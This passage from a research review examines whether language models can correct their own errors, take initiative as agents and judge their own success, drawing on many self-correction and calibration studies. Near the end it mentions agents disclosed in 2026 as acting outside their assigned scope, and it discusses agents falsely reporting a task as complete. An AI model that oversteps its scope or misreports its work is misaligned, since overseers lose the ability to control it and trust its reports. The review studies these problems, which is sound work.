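In practice, the rates probably change between rounds, because the errors that survive the first review are likely harder to find. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rarely rose clearly after the first one or two rounds, regardless of the model's size. A model might correct one mistake in the first round and make a different one in the third.

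### Why a critic may share the author's errors

When a model reviews its own work, it uses the same parameters that produced the work. Suppose a model has wrongly learned from its training text that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and it gives that answer. When asked to check, it finds Sydney just as likely as before and approves the answer. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, list this use of the same model as generator and monitor among four structural reasons why models' reflection fails where human reflection might succeed.

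The argument is weaker for other kinds of error. Models choose tokens partly at random, so a model can write a wrong digit even when it gave the right one a higher probability. It may catch this slip on review because its parameters favour the right digit. Checking an answer can also be easier than finding it. Factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying two proposed factors and comparing the result is easy. If the argument is right, self-review will therefore miss learned falsehoods more often than slips.

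*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested whether models are especially likely to accept their own errors. Six models judged their own and each other's wrong answers to questions about medical images. They made each judgement in a fresh conversation that did not reveal which model had written the answer. The analysis adjusted for how readily each model accepts answers in general and how convincing each model's errors are to all the models. All six were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70 per cent of comparable errors of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90 per cent at the highest.

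A critic with different parameters can avoid some of these shared errors. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. But another model is not always a good critic. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked one another's answers, and errors by stronger models were harder to detect. Weaker models contradicted themselves more often, which made their errors easy to spot. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in difficult mathematical proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were all better at identifying errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, and Gemini was worst at identifying its own.

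To benefit from self-correction, more accurate models need a higher repair rate relative to the rate at which they spoil correct answers, but the errors they still make may be the hardest to repair. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model, from DeepSeek, repaired 17 per cent of its errors, while the other two each repaired a share 1.6 to 1.7 times as large. However, DeepSeek made only 30 errors, so its rate rests on about five repairs.

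### Why early successes did not hold up

In 2023, several methods seemed to show that models could greatly improve their answers by reviewing them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these methods had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. If the first answer was right, the program ended the review, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one. This sets s to zero in the formula. Under this rule, even a model that chose new answers at random would improve its score on a multiple-choice test.

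Huang and colleagues removed this help and asked the models to review their answers, write feedback, and answer again.

| Model and test | First answer | Review that stops when the answer is right | One unaided round | Two unaided rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
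| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy on common sense questions roughly halved when it was asked to find problems with its answers. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the wrong options in this test often look relevant, so the request pushed the model towards one of them. They tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and none improved accuracy. GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per test, so its loss in the first round of mathematics amounts to eight questions. But accuracy fell or stayed level in almost every comparison.

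Huang and colleagues also questioned two other kinds of apparent success. The first involved extra computation, which a review requires but a model could use in other ways. When several copies of a model debated school mathematics problems and produced nine responses in total, they scored 83.0 per cent, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2 per cent. The second involved a constrained writing task, in which an earlier method had given the model fuller instructions during the review than at the start. When Huang and colleagues put those instructions into the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 per cent and the review lowered this to 75.1 per cent.

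These results are strong evidence against the methods of that time. But Huang and colleagues only asked general assistants to review their own work, without training them to do it, and the experiments predate reasoning models.

### Correcting someone else's mistake

A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but does not apply it to its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. He planted an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. He then let the model continue and checked whether it reached the right answer. The "blind spot" is

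blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own text) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 20 per cent of the same errors in its own text has a blind spot of 75 per cent. The average was 64.5 per cent across 14 openly available models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's blind spot was 41.4 per cent. The tests ranged from trivial sums to mathematical solutions containing real mistakes by language models.

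The missing knowledge was easy to bring out. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by an average of 89.3 per cent. The change also raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57 to 90 per cent, close to the 91 per cent of DeepSeek-R1, a related reasoning model.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to post-training. Most of the ordinary training examples he examined contained no words such as "Wait" or "Hold on", because people who write or choose model replies prefer error-free ones. In two collections of text from reasoning models, a typical example had between 30 and 170 such words. He then trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples with corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76 per cent. Under 2 per cent of these examples were about mathematics, but the model still got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather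 than more mathematics.

Tsui acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate the effect of who made an error from the effect of where it appears, which weakens it as a test of whether models treat their own errors differently. An error in the user's message comes before a new reply, while an error in the model's reply comes where the model would often stop writing. Position could explain the more favourable result in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They planted errors within a model's reasoning, where it still had more to write, and found that a range of openly available models, including ones not trained in long reasoning, often corrected them.

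Planted errors are also not typical of the errors a model makes. Tsui collected real mistakes that models had left uncorrected and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The blind spot accounts for at least a small share of uncorrected errors, but models may not know enough to catch many of the others. This fits the shared-parameters argument, as does the finding in *Verification Mirage* that models favoured their own errors even without knowing who had written them.

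### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Reasoning models often write "Wait" without prompting, and many researchers have attributed this to reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), by Essential AI, shows that such behaviour can begin earlier. Essential AI examined 40 versions of OLMo-2, a family of openly available base models, saved at different points in training.

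The researchers gave each version of the model problems with faulty reasoning already written out, followed by "Wait,", and checked whether it still reached the right answer. The problems came from six collections covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge. One version, trained on 198 billion tokens, continued with "we forgot the cow!" and corrected the answer. In 231 of 240 combinations of version and collection, the model recovered from a planted error at least once. Accuracy rose with more training, and the model sometimes recovered even without "Wait,".

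The models found it harder to correct their own errors. The researchers tested them only on questions that every version of the same size had answered wrongly, and the models corrected at least one of these errors in 154 of the 240 combinations. With more training, they became much more likely to say they had made a mistake, but their success in fixing it improved less consistently. On general knowledge, the correlation with the logarithm of training computation was 0.73 for admitting an error and only 0.09 for answering correctly.

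These figures show that reinforcement learning is not the only source of reflection, but the tests were easy to pass. A combination counted if it produced a single success. Every answer in the second test was wrong, so a model that always wrote "I made a mistake" would have been right each time. The test therefore gives no spoil rate (how often self-review turns a correct answer into a wrong one), which is needed to calculate whether self-review improves accuracy overall.

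Reinforcement learning may still strengthen models' ability to find and repair their own mistakes. Zhang cites SCoRe, a method from Kumar and colleagues, as evidence that reinforcement learning can train models to correct their own responses. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so. They also judged other models' solutions well and needed fewer tokens to solve a problem, perhaps because they spent less text on pointless checks.

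### What reasoning models do after their first answer

A reasoning model often reaches an answer, then checks it for several paragraphs before replying to the user. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined whether this checking changes the answer. They collected 3,427 pieces of written reasoning from each of eight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematical problems. Another language model marked every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer. People checked a sample of these marks and accepted 94 per cent.

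When models kept reasoning after giving an answer, over 90 per cent of their reflections confirmed it, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2 per cent of reflections changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection after the first answer used 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, although they made more mistakes on the hard ones.

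A high rate of confirmation is not in itself a fault, because models should confirm correct answers. The small improvement is stronger evidence of weak self-correction, because the harder tests left the models many errors to repair. However, Kang and colleagues counted only what came after the first complete answer. If a model caught a wrong intermediate step before that, they would have credited the correction to the first answer. Their results therefore do not rule out useful correction earlier in the reasoning.

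Kang and colleagues also trained two smaller models on reasoning that stopped after either the first or the sixth mention of an answer, using the same total number of training tokens. The models trained on longer reflection were 4.05 percentage points more accurate on average. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from better reflection, so training on text with a lot of self-correction can improve a model without making it much better at correcting itself. Kang and colleagues suggest that long reflections expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

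*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined changes of direction at any point in the reasoning, which covers some of what Kang and colleagues left out. Such changes were rare, and the answers that followed them were generally less accurate. The changes may not have caused the lower accuracy, since a model may be more likely to change direction on problems that are hard for it. Still, the result does not support the idea that sudden insights explain the success of reasoning models.

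These findings seem to conflict with Tsui's, in which reasoning models had little or no blind spot. The results probably differ because Tsui planted mistakes that a reasoning model would seldom make, whereas in ordinary use the model has to correct wrong answers that its own reasoning has just supported.

### Where self-review works in 2026

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on tasks where they expected self-review to help. One was satisfiability, in which a model has to choose true or false for each variable so that every part of a logical formula is true. For example, "(A or B) and (not A or C)" is true if A and C are true, whatever B is. Finding values that work can be very hard in a long formula, but checking them only requires going through the parts in turn. They also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning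 problems, and the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam. The paper's counts imply the following repair and spoil rates.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
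| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Humanity's Last Exam | 16.5% | 19% | 52% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

The results on satisfiability problems contradict the third claim. The models corrected most of their errors and changed almost no correct answers to wrong ones, without being told which answers were wrong. Across BBEH problem types, gains were also larger where answers were easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This figure is only a rough indication, because two language models rated how easy the answers were to verify.

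Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's gain on Humanity's Last Exam is less impressive than it looks. The review changed half of the model's right answers to wrong ones and raised its score only because so few answers were right at first. With five options per question, random guessing would score 20 per cent, so the model could improve on its initial 16.5 per cent just by choosing again. On BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro Preview spoiled a much smaller share of its right answers but gained only one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. Stav and colleagues suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while they reason, which would leave fewer mistakes for a separate review to fix.

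Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse after reviewing its clues in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to help another find certain words. It changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, so the review could hardly have singled out the bad clues. Stav and colleagues did not compare reviews with other uses of the same computation, such as taking the most common of several answers, so Huang and colleagues' objection on this point still applies.

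Zhang's experiments covered 29 openly available models and three tasks. Asking the models to review their answers lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. On the reading questions, average accuracy fell with all five wordings of the request. It fell least with a neutral wording, while forceful instructions to switch answers spoiled more answers than they corrected.

Some gains in such experiments may also come from better formatting. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a marking program may fail to find the answer in a model's first reply but find it in the second. The program then records a repair, even if the answer was the same both times. This may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's large gain in Zhang's experiment, since its starting score of 17.4 per cent is low for school mathematics.

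If a review helps on some questions and harms on others, a system could try to use it only where it is likely to help. Zhang tested gates, which are small classifiers that use signals in the first answer, such as its confidence, to decide whether to request a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8 per cent at first, 72.3 when it always revised its answers, and 86.0 with a gate. But on a test of causal reasoning, another Qwen model rose from 56.1 to 83.7 per cent when it always revised, and did not improve with its gate. Zhang calls these results exploratory because he could not confirm for every model that the gate was designed without the data used to evaluate it. They suggest that a signal of error can help in deciding when to revise, even if the model cannot always fix a low-confidence answer.

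### Review with outside evidence

Outside evidence, such as test results, can change both rates in the formula. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, 90 of them correct, and tests them all. The tests fail 8 of the 10 wrong programs and none of the correct ones. If the model revises only those 8 and repairs half of them, accuracy rises from 90 to 94 per cent. It cannot break a correct program, because it doesn't revise any. The model may be no better at repairing programs than before, but it no longer has to judge which ones need repair.

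In mathematics, a proof checker can find errors by testing each step against fixed rules. For questions of fact, a search can supply information the model's parameters lack. How much these checks help depends on the quality of the evidence. A faulty test may reject a correct program, and a web page may repeat a misconception the model learned in training.

*The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) compared reviews with and without such evidence. GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash each worked on 48 sequences of tasks in arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. They had to improve their answer ten times. In half of the sequences, they received one outside check at the third round, such as a calculation or the verification of a fact. DeVilling measured how much of the text changed between rounds, with 0 meaning no change.

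Without the check, this measure fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh. Accuracy in arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly, so the models were mostly rewording their answers. In runs with the check, the measure rose from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after it. DeVilling concludes that reflection without outside evidence has a structural limit.

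The experiment supports the first part of this account better than the second. A model that has found the right answer should stop changing it, so a decline in rewording is a problem only where errors remain. New information will also change a text whether or not it makes the answer more accurate, and DeVilling reports no gain in accuracy from the check. He tested only three small models from 2024. Huang and colleagues' comparison is more direct evidence that outside information improves answers, although in their case that information was the correct answer.

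The third claim is therefore false as a general rule, but how false depends on the task. A model can check a proposed solution to a logical formula using only the formula. The question about the botanist's thesis, however, contains nothing the model can check its invented title against, so searching a library catalogue would probably help more than further reflection.

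## Whether current systems are still passive

A model that needs a library catalogue has to search it, and the fourth claim is that AI systems do nothing of the kind unless someone tells them to. Golilarz and colleagues call current systems passive, a word that covers at least four different failings. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to find out why its website charges some customers twice. The agent could be passive in any of these senses:

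- It acts only when prompted, so it needs a new instruction for every file it opens and every test it runs.
- It does not seek missing information. It never looks at the payment records or asks which customers complained.
- It does not revise its goals, and keeps working on its first theory of the fault after the evidence has ruled that theory out.
- It does not learn from its own record, so it makes the same mistake on a similar job next month.

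### The argument from active inference

Active inference, a theory of how living things perceive and act, gives a reason to call AI passive. *Active inference goes to school* explains that, in this theory, the brain has a generative model, which represents the causes of its sensations and predicts what it will sense next. When a prediction fails, an organism can change its model or change the world. For example, someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can revise that expectation or put on a coat.

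An agent of this kind chooses between actions by comparing their expected free energy. According to *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex*, this quantity combines two aims, which are to reach preferred outcomes and to reduce uncertainty. In simplified form,

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected value of the outcome)

and the agent picks the action with the lowest total. Suppose the coding agent considers two causes of the double charges equally likely. A log file that would settle the matter has an expected information gain of ln 2, or 0.69. A test that points to the right cause 80 per cent of the time has a gain of only 0.19, and repeating a test with a known result has a gain of zero. Other things being equal, the agent opens the log file without being told to. Once it is certain of the cause, it has nothing to gain from further investigation.

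In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr, Clark, Friston and colleagues use this theory to contrast living organisms with what they call passive AI. They accept that brains and language models both rely on generative models, but argue that the two acquire them differently. An organism must predict and control the effects of its own actions to stay alive, so every action tests its model. A language model learns from data without intervening in the world that the data describe. They conclude that language models therefore lack an essential foundation for genuine understanding, and suggest that future systems might first learn by interacting with the world, as animals do.

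This describes the training of a base model well, but it fits agents less closely. In *Bridging Predictive Minds*, Kulveit argues that language models already fit the theory except that they lack a tight feedback loop between acting and perceiving the effects. He thinks this loop may close, and that models may become more self-aware as a result. A coding agent partly closes the loop when it edits a file, runs the tests and reads the results. If developers also train the agent by reinforcement learning on such tasks, the effects of its actions change its parameters too.

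Even then, an organism differs from an agent in having something at stake. *The Problem of Meaning* proposes that the drive to minimise expected free energy could give an artificial agent a standard of its own, so that information would matter to the agent and not just to its users. The paper also raises the objection that a system that models autonomy may not have any, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. Behavioural tests cannot easily settle whether anything matters to a machine, but they can show what it does without instruction.

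### Hours of work from one instruction

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, gives models software tasks and measures how long human programmers need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's success rate to the human working time. The length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these figures:

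| Model | Released | Human working time at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | before GPT-4 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The times show how long the work takes a person, not how long the model runs. They are also imprecise for the newest models, which solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, from Faster, Please!, reports that Claude Mythos Preview later completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, and relays METR's warning that measurements at that level are noisy.

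Even the lower end of the range for Opus 4.6 is hard to reconcile with the first sense of passivity. A programmer who spends five hours on a task makes many decisions that nobody specified, and a model that completes the same task has to make decisions of its own. A person still has to assign the task, but most employees are assigned tasks too.

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard, however. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that reliability is the central problem with generative AI and that METR's main graph does not address it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If the same type of curve held at higher success rates, its horizon at 90 per cent would be about 7 minutes.

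The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several differences that METR acknowledges: a program scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom limited, and few tasks punish mistakes. In a real job, an agent that deletes the wrong customer records cannot always try again. Longer exchanges with users also seem harder for agents. On TRIP-Bench, where a task can have 15 user turns and more than 150 tool calls, agents succeed at most half the time on the easy part and less than a tenth of the time on the hardest parts. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, cite these results as evidence that overall scores don't show where an agent fails.

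Evidence from AI companies supports the same conclusion. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data released by OpenAI and Google to argue that agents manage much shorter tasks in real work than METR's benchmark implies. METR also examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026 and found that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check this account in detail.

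### What the harness does and what training does

Upreti and colleagues divide the loop in which an agent runs into four components: planning, memory, tools and control flow. They write one complete run as

τ = (o₀, a₁, o₁, …, a_k, o_k)

where each a is an action, such as a call to a tool, and each o is what the agent observes, such as the tool's output. The harness keeps this sequence going, and its control flow can include rules for handling errors, retrying and stopping. So an agent that works all night does so partly because a simple program keeps running it.

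Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Claude models real software faults to repair, with up to 70 tool calls for each. The harness kept the model working by sending a status message after every call, but the model chose which command to run next and could end the task early by writing an agreed phrase.

Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to better harnesses and tools for running and verifying code, and doubts that larger models explain it. He may be right about particular products. But when researchers run different models in the same loop, the loop cannot explain why some solve more tasks than others. Useful choices, such as opening the payment log after a failed test instead of repeating the test, must come from training. The system's initiative depends on both the model and the loop, and very little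 of it would remain without either.

### Looking up information and asking for it

An agent that reads files and runs tests is seeking information that its instructions did not contain, so it is not completely passive in the second sense. Some information is not in any file, though. The agent may learn from the website's code why customers paid twice, but it would have to ask whether the company wants to refund them automatically.

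In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, reasoning models often invented missing details, and in Cacioli's, two strong models almost never requested a hint. These results give some reason to doubt that models will ask users for information they lack, but neither experiment tested this directly with agents.

A fairer test would give the model two versions of each task, one complete and one with an important detail removed, so that always asking would not look perfect. Questions also need a cost, because they take up the user's time. If an answer would prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

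(1 − p) × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking

where p is the probability that the agent's guess is right. Suppose a wrong guess about refunds wastes 60 minutes and a question takes 5. An agent with a 70 per cent chance of guessing correctly should ask, because going ahead wastes 18 minutes on average. If the agent puts its chance at 95 per cent, it expects to waste only 3 minutes and goes ahead. An overconfident agent will therefore ask too few questions even if it follows the rule perfectly.

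### Giving up on tasks and learning from failure

Golilarz and colleagues say that AI systems cannot adjust or abandon goals, whereas living things do so in response to risk, likely rewards and repeated failure. An agent's final goal is different from the smaller goals it sets along the way. The company chose the final goal of ending the double charges, but the agent may have chosen to examine the payment software first, and it can drop that plan without questioning the assignment. To test whether an agent adapts, Upreti and colleagues suggest inserting different kinds of error into a tool's output. The agent has adapted if it identifies the error and changes its approach, rather than repeating the same call regardless of the error.

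Barkan and colleagues tested a related decision, whether to take on a task at all. They offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model that accepted a contract gained a dollar if its code passed the tests and lost a dollar if it failed. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success. The earlier contracts and their results stayed in the model's prompt, so it could learn from them without any change to its parameters. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could solve about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average.

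Some models became more selective. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting roughly half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and still earned about nothing. This contradicts the claim that no AI system can give up a course of action after repeated failure. However, the models' goal of maximising profit came from the prompt, as did the instructions to remember their failures and decline doubtful contracts.

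The models that earned more had mostly become more cautious, not better at identifying the tasks they could do. Suppose a model accepts 97 per cent of the contracts it can fulfil and 87 per cent of those it cannot, and earns an average of 5 cents per contract. With the same ability to tell them apart but a stricter standard, it might accept 65 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second, and earn 15 cents. The models' confidence changed less than their decisions. Every model still predicted success on more than half of the contracts, despite a record of failing half the time.

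Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made approximately rational decisions based on estimates that were too high. In experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Moon, models largely ignored stated penalties or thresholds. These findings can both be true because the studies tested rationality differently. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's threshold from its own decisions, so a model counted as rational if it applied a consistent standard, even an overly cautious one. Wang and colleagues and Moon checked whether models followed the standard implied by the scoring rule, which a consistent model could easily fail to do.

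Experience without feedback can even make a model's estimate worse. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) had people and two chatbots guess what 20 quick sketches depicted. The people and chatbots first predicted their scores after five practice sketches with the answers shown. After the main round, which gave no feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

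| | Correct guesses out of 20 | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

People's estimates became more accurate after they had done the task. ChatGPT's average error started out smaller than people's but grew from 1.5 sketches to 3.7. Gemini recognised almost none of the sketches and then estimated that it had recognised most of them. ChatGPT's confidence in individual guesses separated right from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.79 for people, but its estimate of the total did not reflect this.

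Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models may have no equivalent. The internal signals described earlier could in principle serve the same purpose, so the problem may be that models do not use them when they look back over a whole task. The models tested were from 2024, and recognising sketches was a fairly new skill for them. In predicting football results and Oscar winners, the chatbots Cash and colleagues tested were about as well calibrated as people, or better.

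A deployed model does not normally update its parameters from its own successes and failures, so Golilarz and colleagues are largely right about the fourth sense of passivity. A harness can partly compensate by saving notes and retrieving them in a later session. The coding agent could then read next month that it had blamed the wrong part of the payment software. But Upreti and colleagues point out that stored information is of little use if the agent doesn't reconcile it with what it learns later. They also cite MIRROR, a test of 16 models in which the models often failed to update their knowledge of their own abilities after feedback.

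AI systems can be too passive, but they can also take too much initiative. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their assigned scope, which suggests that initiative had grown without a matching increase in self-regulation.

### Whether agents know how a task is going

Before an agent starts a task, an estimate of its own success can help it decide whether to take the task on or pass it to a stronger model. If the estimate falls midway, the agent has reason to change its plan. At the end, the estimate determines whether the agent should report that the work is done or ask someone to check it.

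Barkan and colleagues tested the first kind of estimate on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated how many it would solve, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for tasks they could solve than for tasks they could not. In this experiment and the one with contracts, the models were not allowed to reason at length before estimating, because they might have solved the problem while doing so.

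Newer agents are also overconfident before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, all the models lowered their predictions, but by less than their success rates fell, so each gap grew by two or three points.

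As the models worked on the software faults, Barkan and colleagues asked each one after every tool call how likely it was to succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked, and of the ten models only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at separating successes from failures after submitting their work than after the first step. The researchers had expected estimates to improve during a task, since an agent reads the code and sees which tests fail.

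The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, so at first they became better at telling success from failure. It then slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too, which cancelled the improvement. They seem to have treated the amount of work they had done as evidence of progress, though the experiment did not test this. Some of them judged the outcome much better when asked to reflect on the finished work. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

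If the automatic tests rejected some correct repairs, the models would look more overconfident than they were, but that would not explain why their confidence rose during the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) also found overconfidence in tasks with many steps, and it rejects the explanation that models favour their own work.

An agent that is highly confident at the end of a task can falsely claim to have finished it. The coding agent might report that it has fixed the double charges when it has fixed only one of two causes. If it believed its repair was complete, better self-assessment could have prevented the false report. If it knew it had skipped the final test and still reported success, the problem was dishonesty rather than poor self-assessment. The user sees the same message in both cases. Also asking the agent how likely it is that the repair is complete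 can help distinguish them, because an honest but mistaken agent should give a high probability. A dishonest agent might do the same, so a record of the tests it ran is stronger evidence.

### How small errors add up

Poor monitoring does more harm in long tasks because every step is another chance to go wrong. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability r, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps correctly with probability rⁿ. If r is 99 per cent, the agent completes 100 steps without an error only 37 per cent of the time.

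An agent that catches mistakes as it goes can do much better. If it notices and repairs a share d of its mistakes before they affect later work, each step ends correctly with probability r + (1 − r)d.

| Steps | No mistakes caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 61% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.7% | 37% |

On a 10-step task, catching 90 per cent of mistakes raises the success rate by about 9 percentage points. On a 100-step task, the same ability raises it by 54 points. On a 1,000-step task, an agent that catches no mistakes almost never succeeds.

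Checking can also introduce errors into correct work, as it does in intrinsic self-correction. If the agent catches 90 per cent of its mistakes but wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct steps, its success rate over 100 steps is 33 per cent, slightly lower than without checks.

Real tasks do not follow this formula exactly. Some mistakes do no harm, and a failed test may reveal a mistake long after it was made. Length also seems to be only part of what makes a task difficult. If Claude Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time, its 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about 93 minutes. The measured figure was 27 minutes, so the model must have failed on many fairly short tasks. An agent that could recognise such tasks would know when to ask for help, but the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested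 became more confident the longer they worked on tasks they were failing.

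## How self-assessment changes as models grow

An agent that becomes more confident on tasks it is failing needs better self-assessment, and the simplest hope is that the next, larger model will have it. The fifth claim denies this and holds that larger models will have the same gaps. A more pessimistic version holds that the gaps grow with the model, which could mean any of the following:

- Calibration gets worse, so stated confidence moves further away from accuracy.
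- Discrimination gets worse, so confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well.
- A larger share of the model's errors come with high confidence.
- People find the errors harder to notice.
- Self-assessment improves, but more slowly than ability.

A larger model can make fewer confident errors than a small one even though a larger share of its errors are confident. Suppose a small model makes 40 errors in 100 answers and states 20 of them with confidence, while a larger model makes 10 errors and states 8 of them with confidence. The number of confident errors falls from 20 to 8, but their share of all errors rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

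The cleanest way to test the effect of size is to compare models from the same family, such as the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Successive generations, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, also differ in post-training, and companies seldom publish their sizes, so an improvement from one to the next may have little to do with size. Reasoning length is also separate from size, because a model can write more steps without having more parameters.

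### Larger models of the same family

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 21 ways of estimating uncertainty on trivia, school mathematics and short programming tasks, using two sizes each of Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 as well as DeepSeek-V3. When the models answered without written reasoning, methods that ask a model to judge its own answer worked roughly 7 to 10 per cent better for the larger Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models than for the smaller ones.

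The gain was uneven. This table gives the AUROC of two such signals for Qwen3: the model's stated confidence, and P(True), the probability it assigns to its answer being true.

| Task | Signal | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | P(True) | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Trivia | Stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| School mathematics | P(True) | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| School mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.59 |
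| Programming | P(True) | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Programming | Stated confidence | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On trivia, the larger model was much better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On programming, neither stated confidence nor P(True) got better at this, although the margins of error there are ±0.04 to ±0.05. Better discrimination did not always bring better calibration. On trivia, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.63 to 0.20, but that of P(True) went from 0.51 to 0.53.

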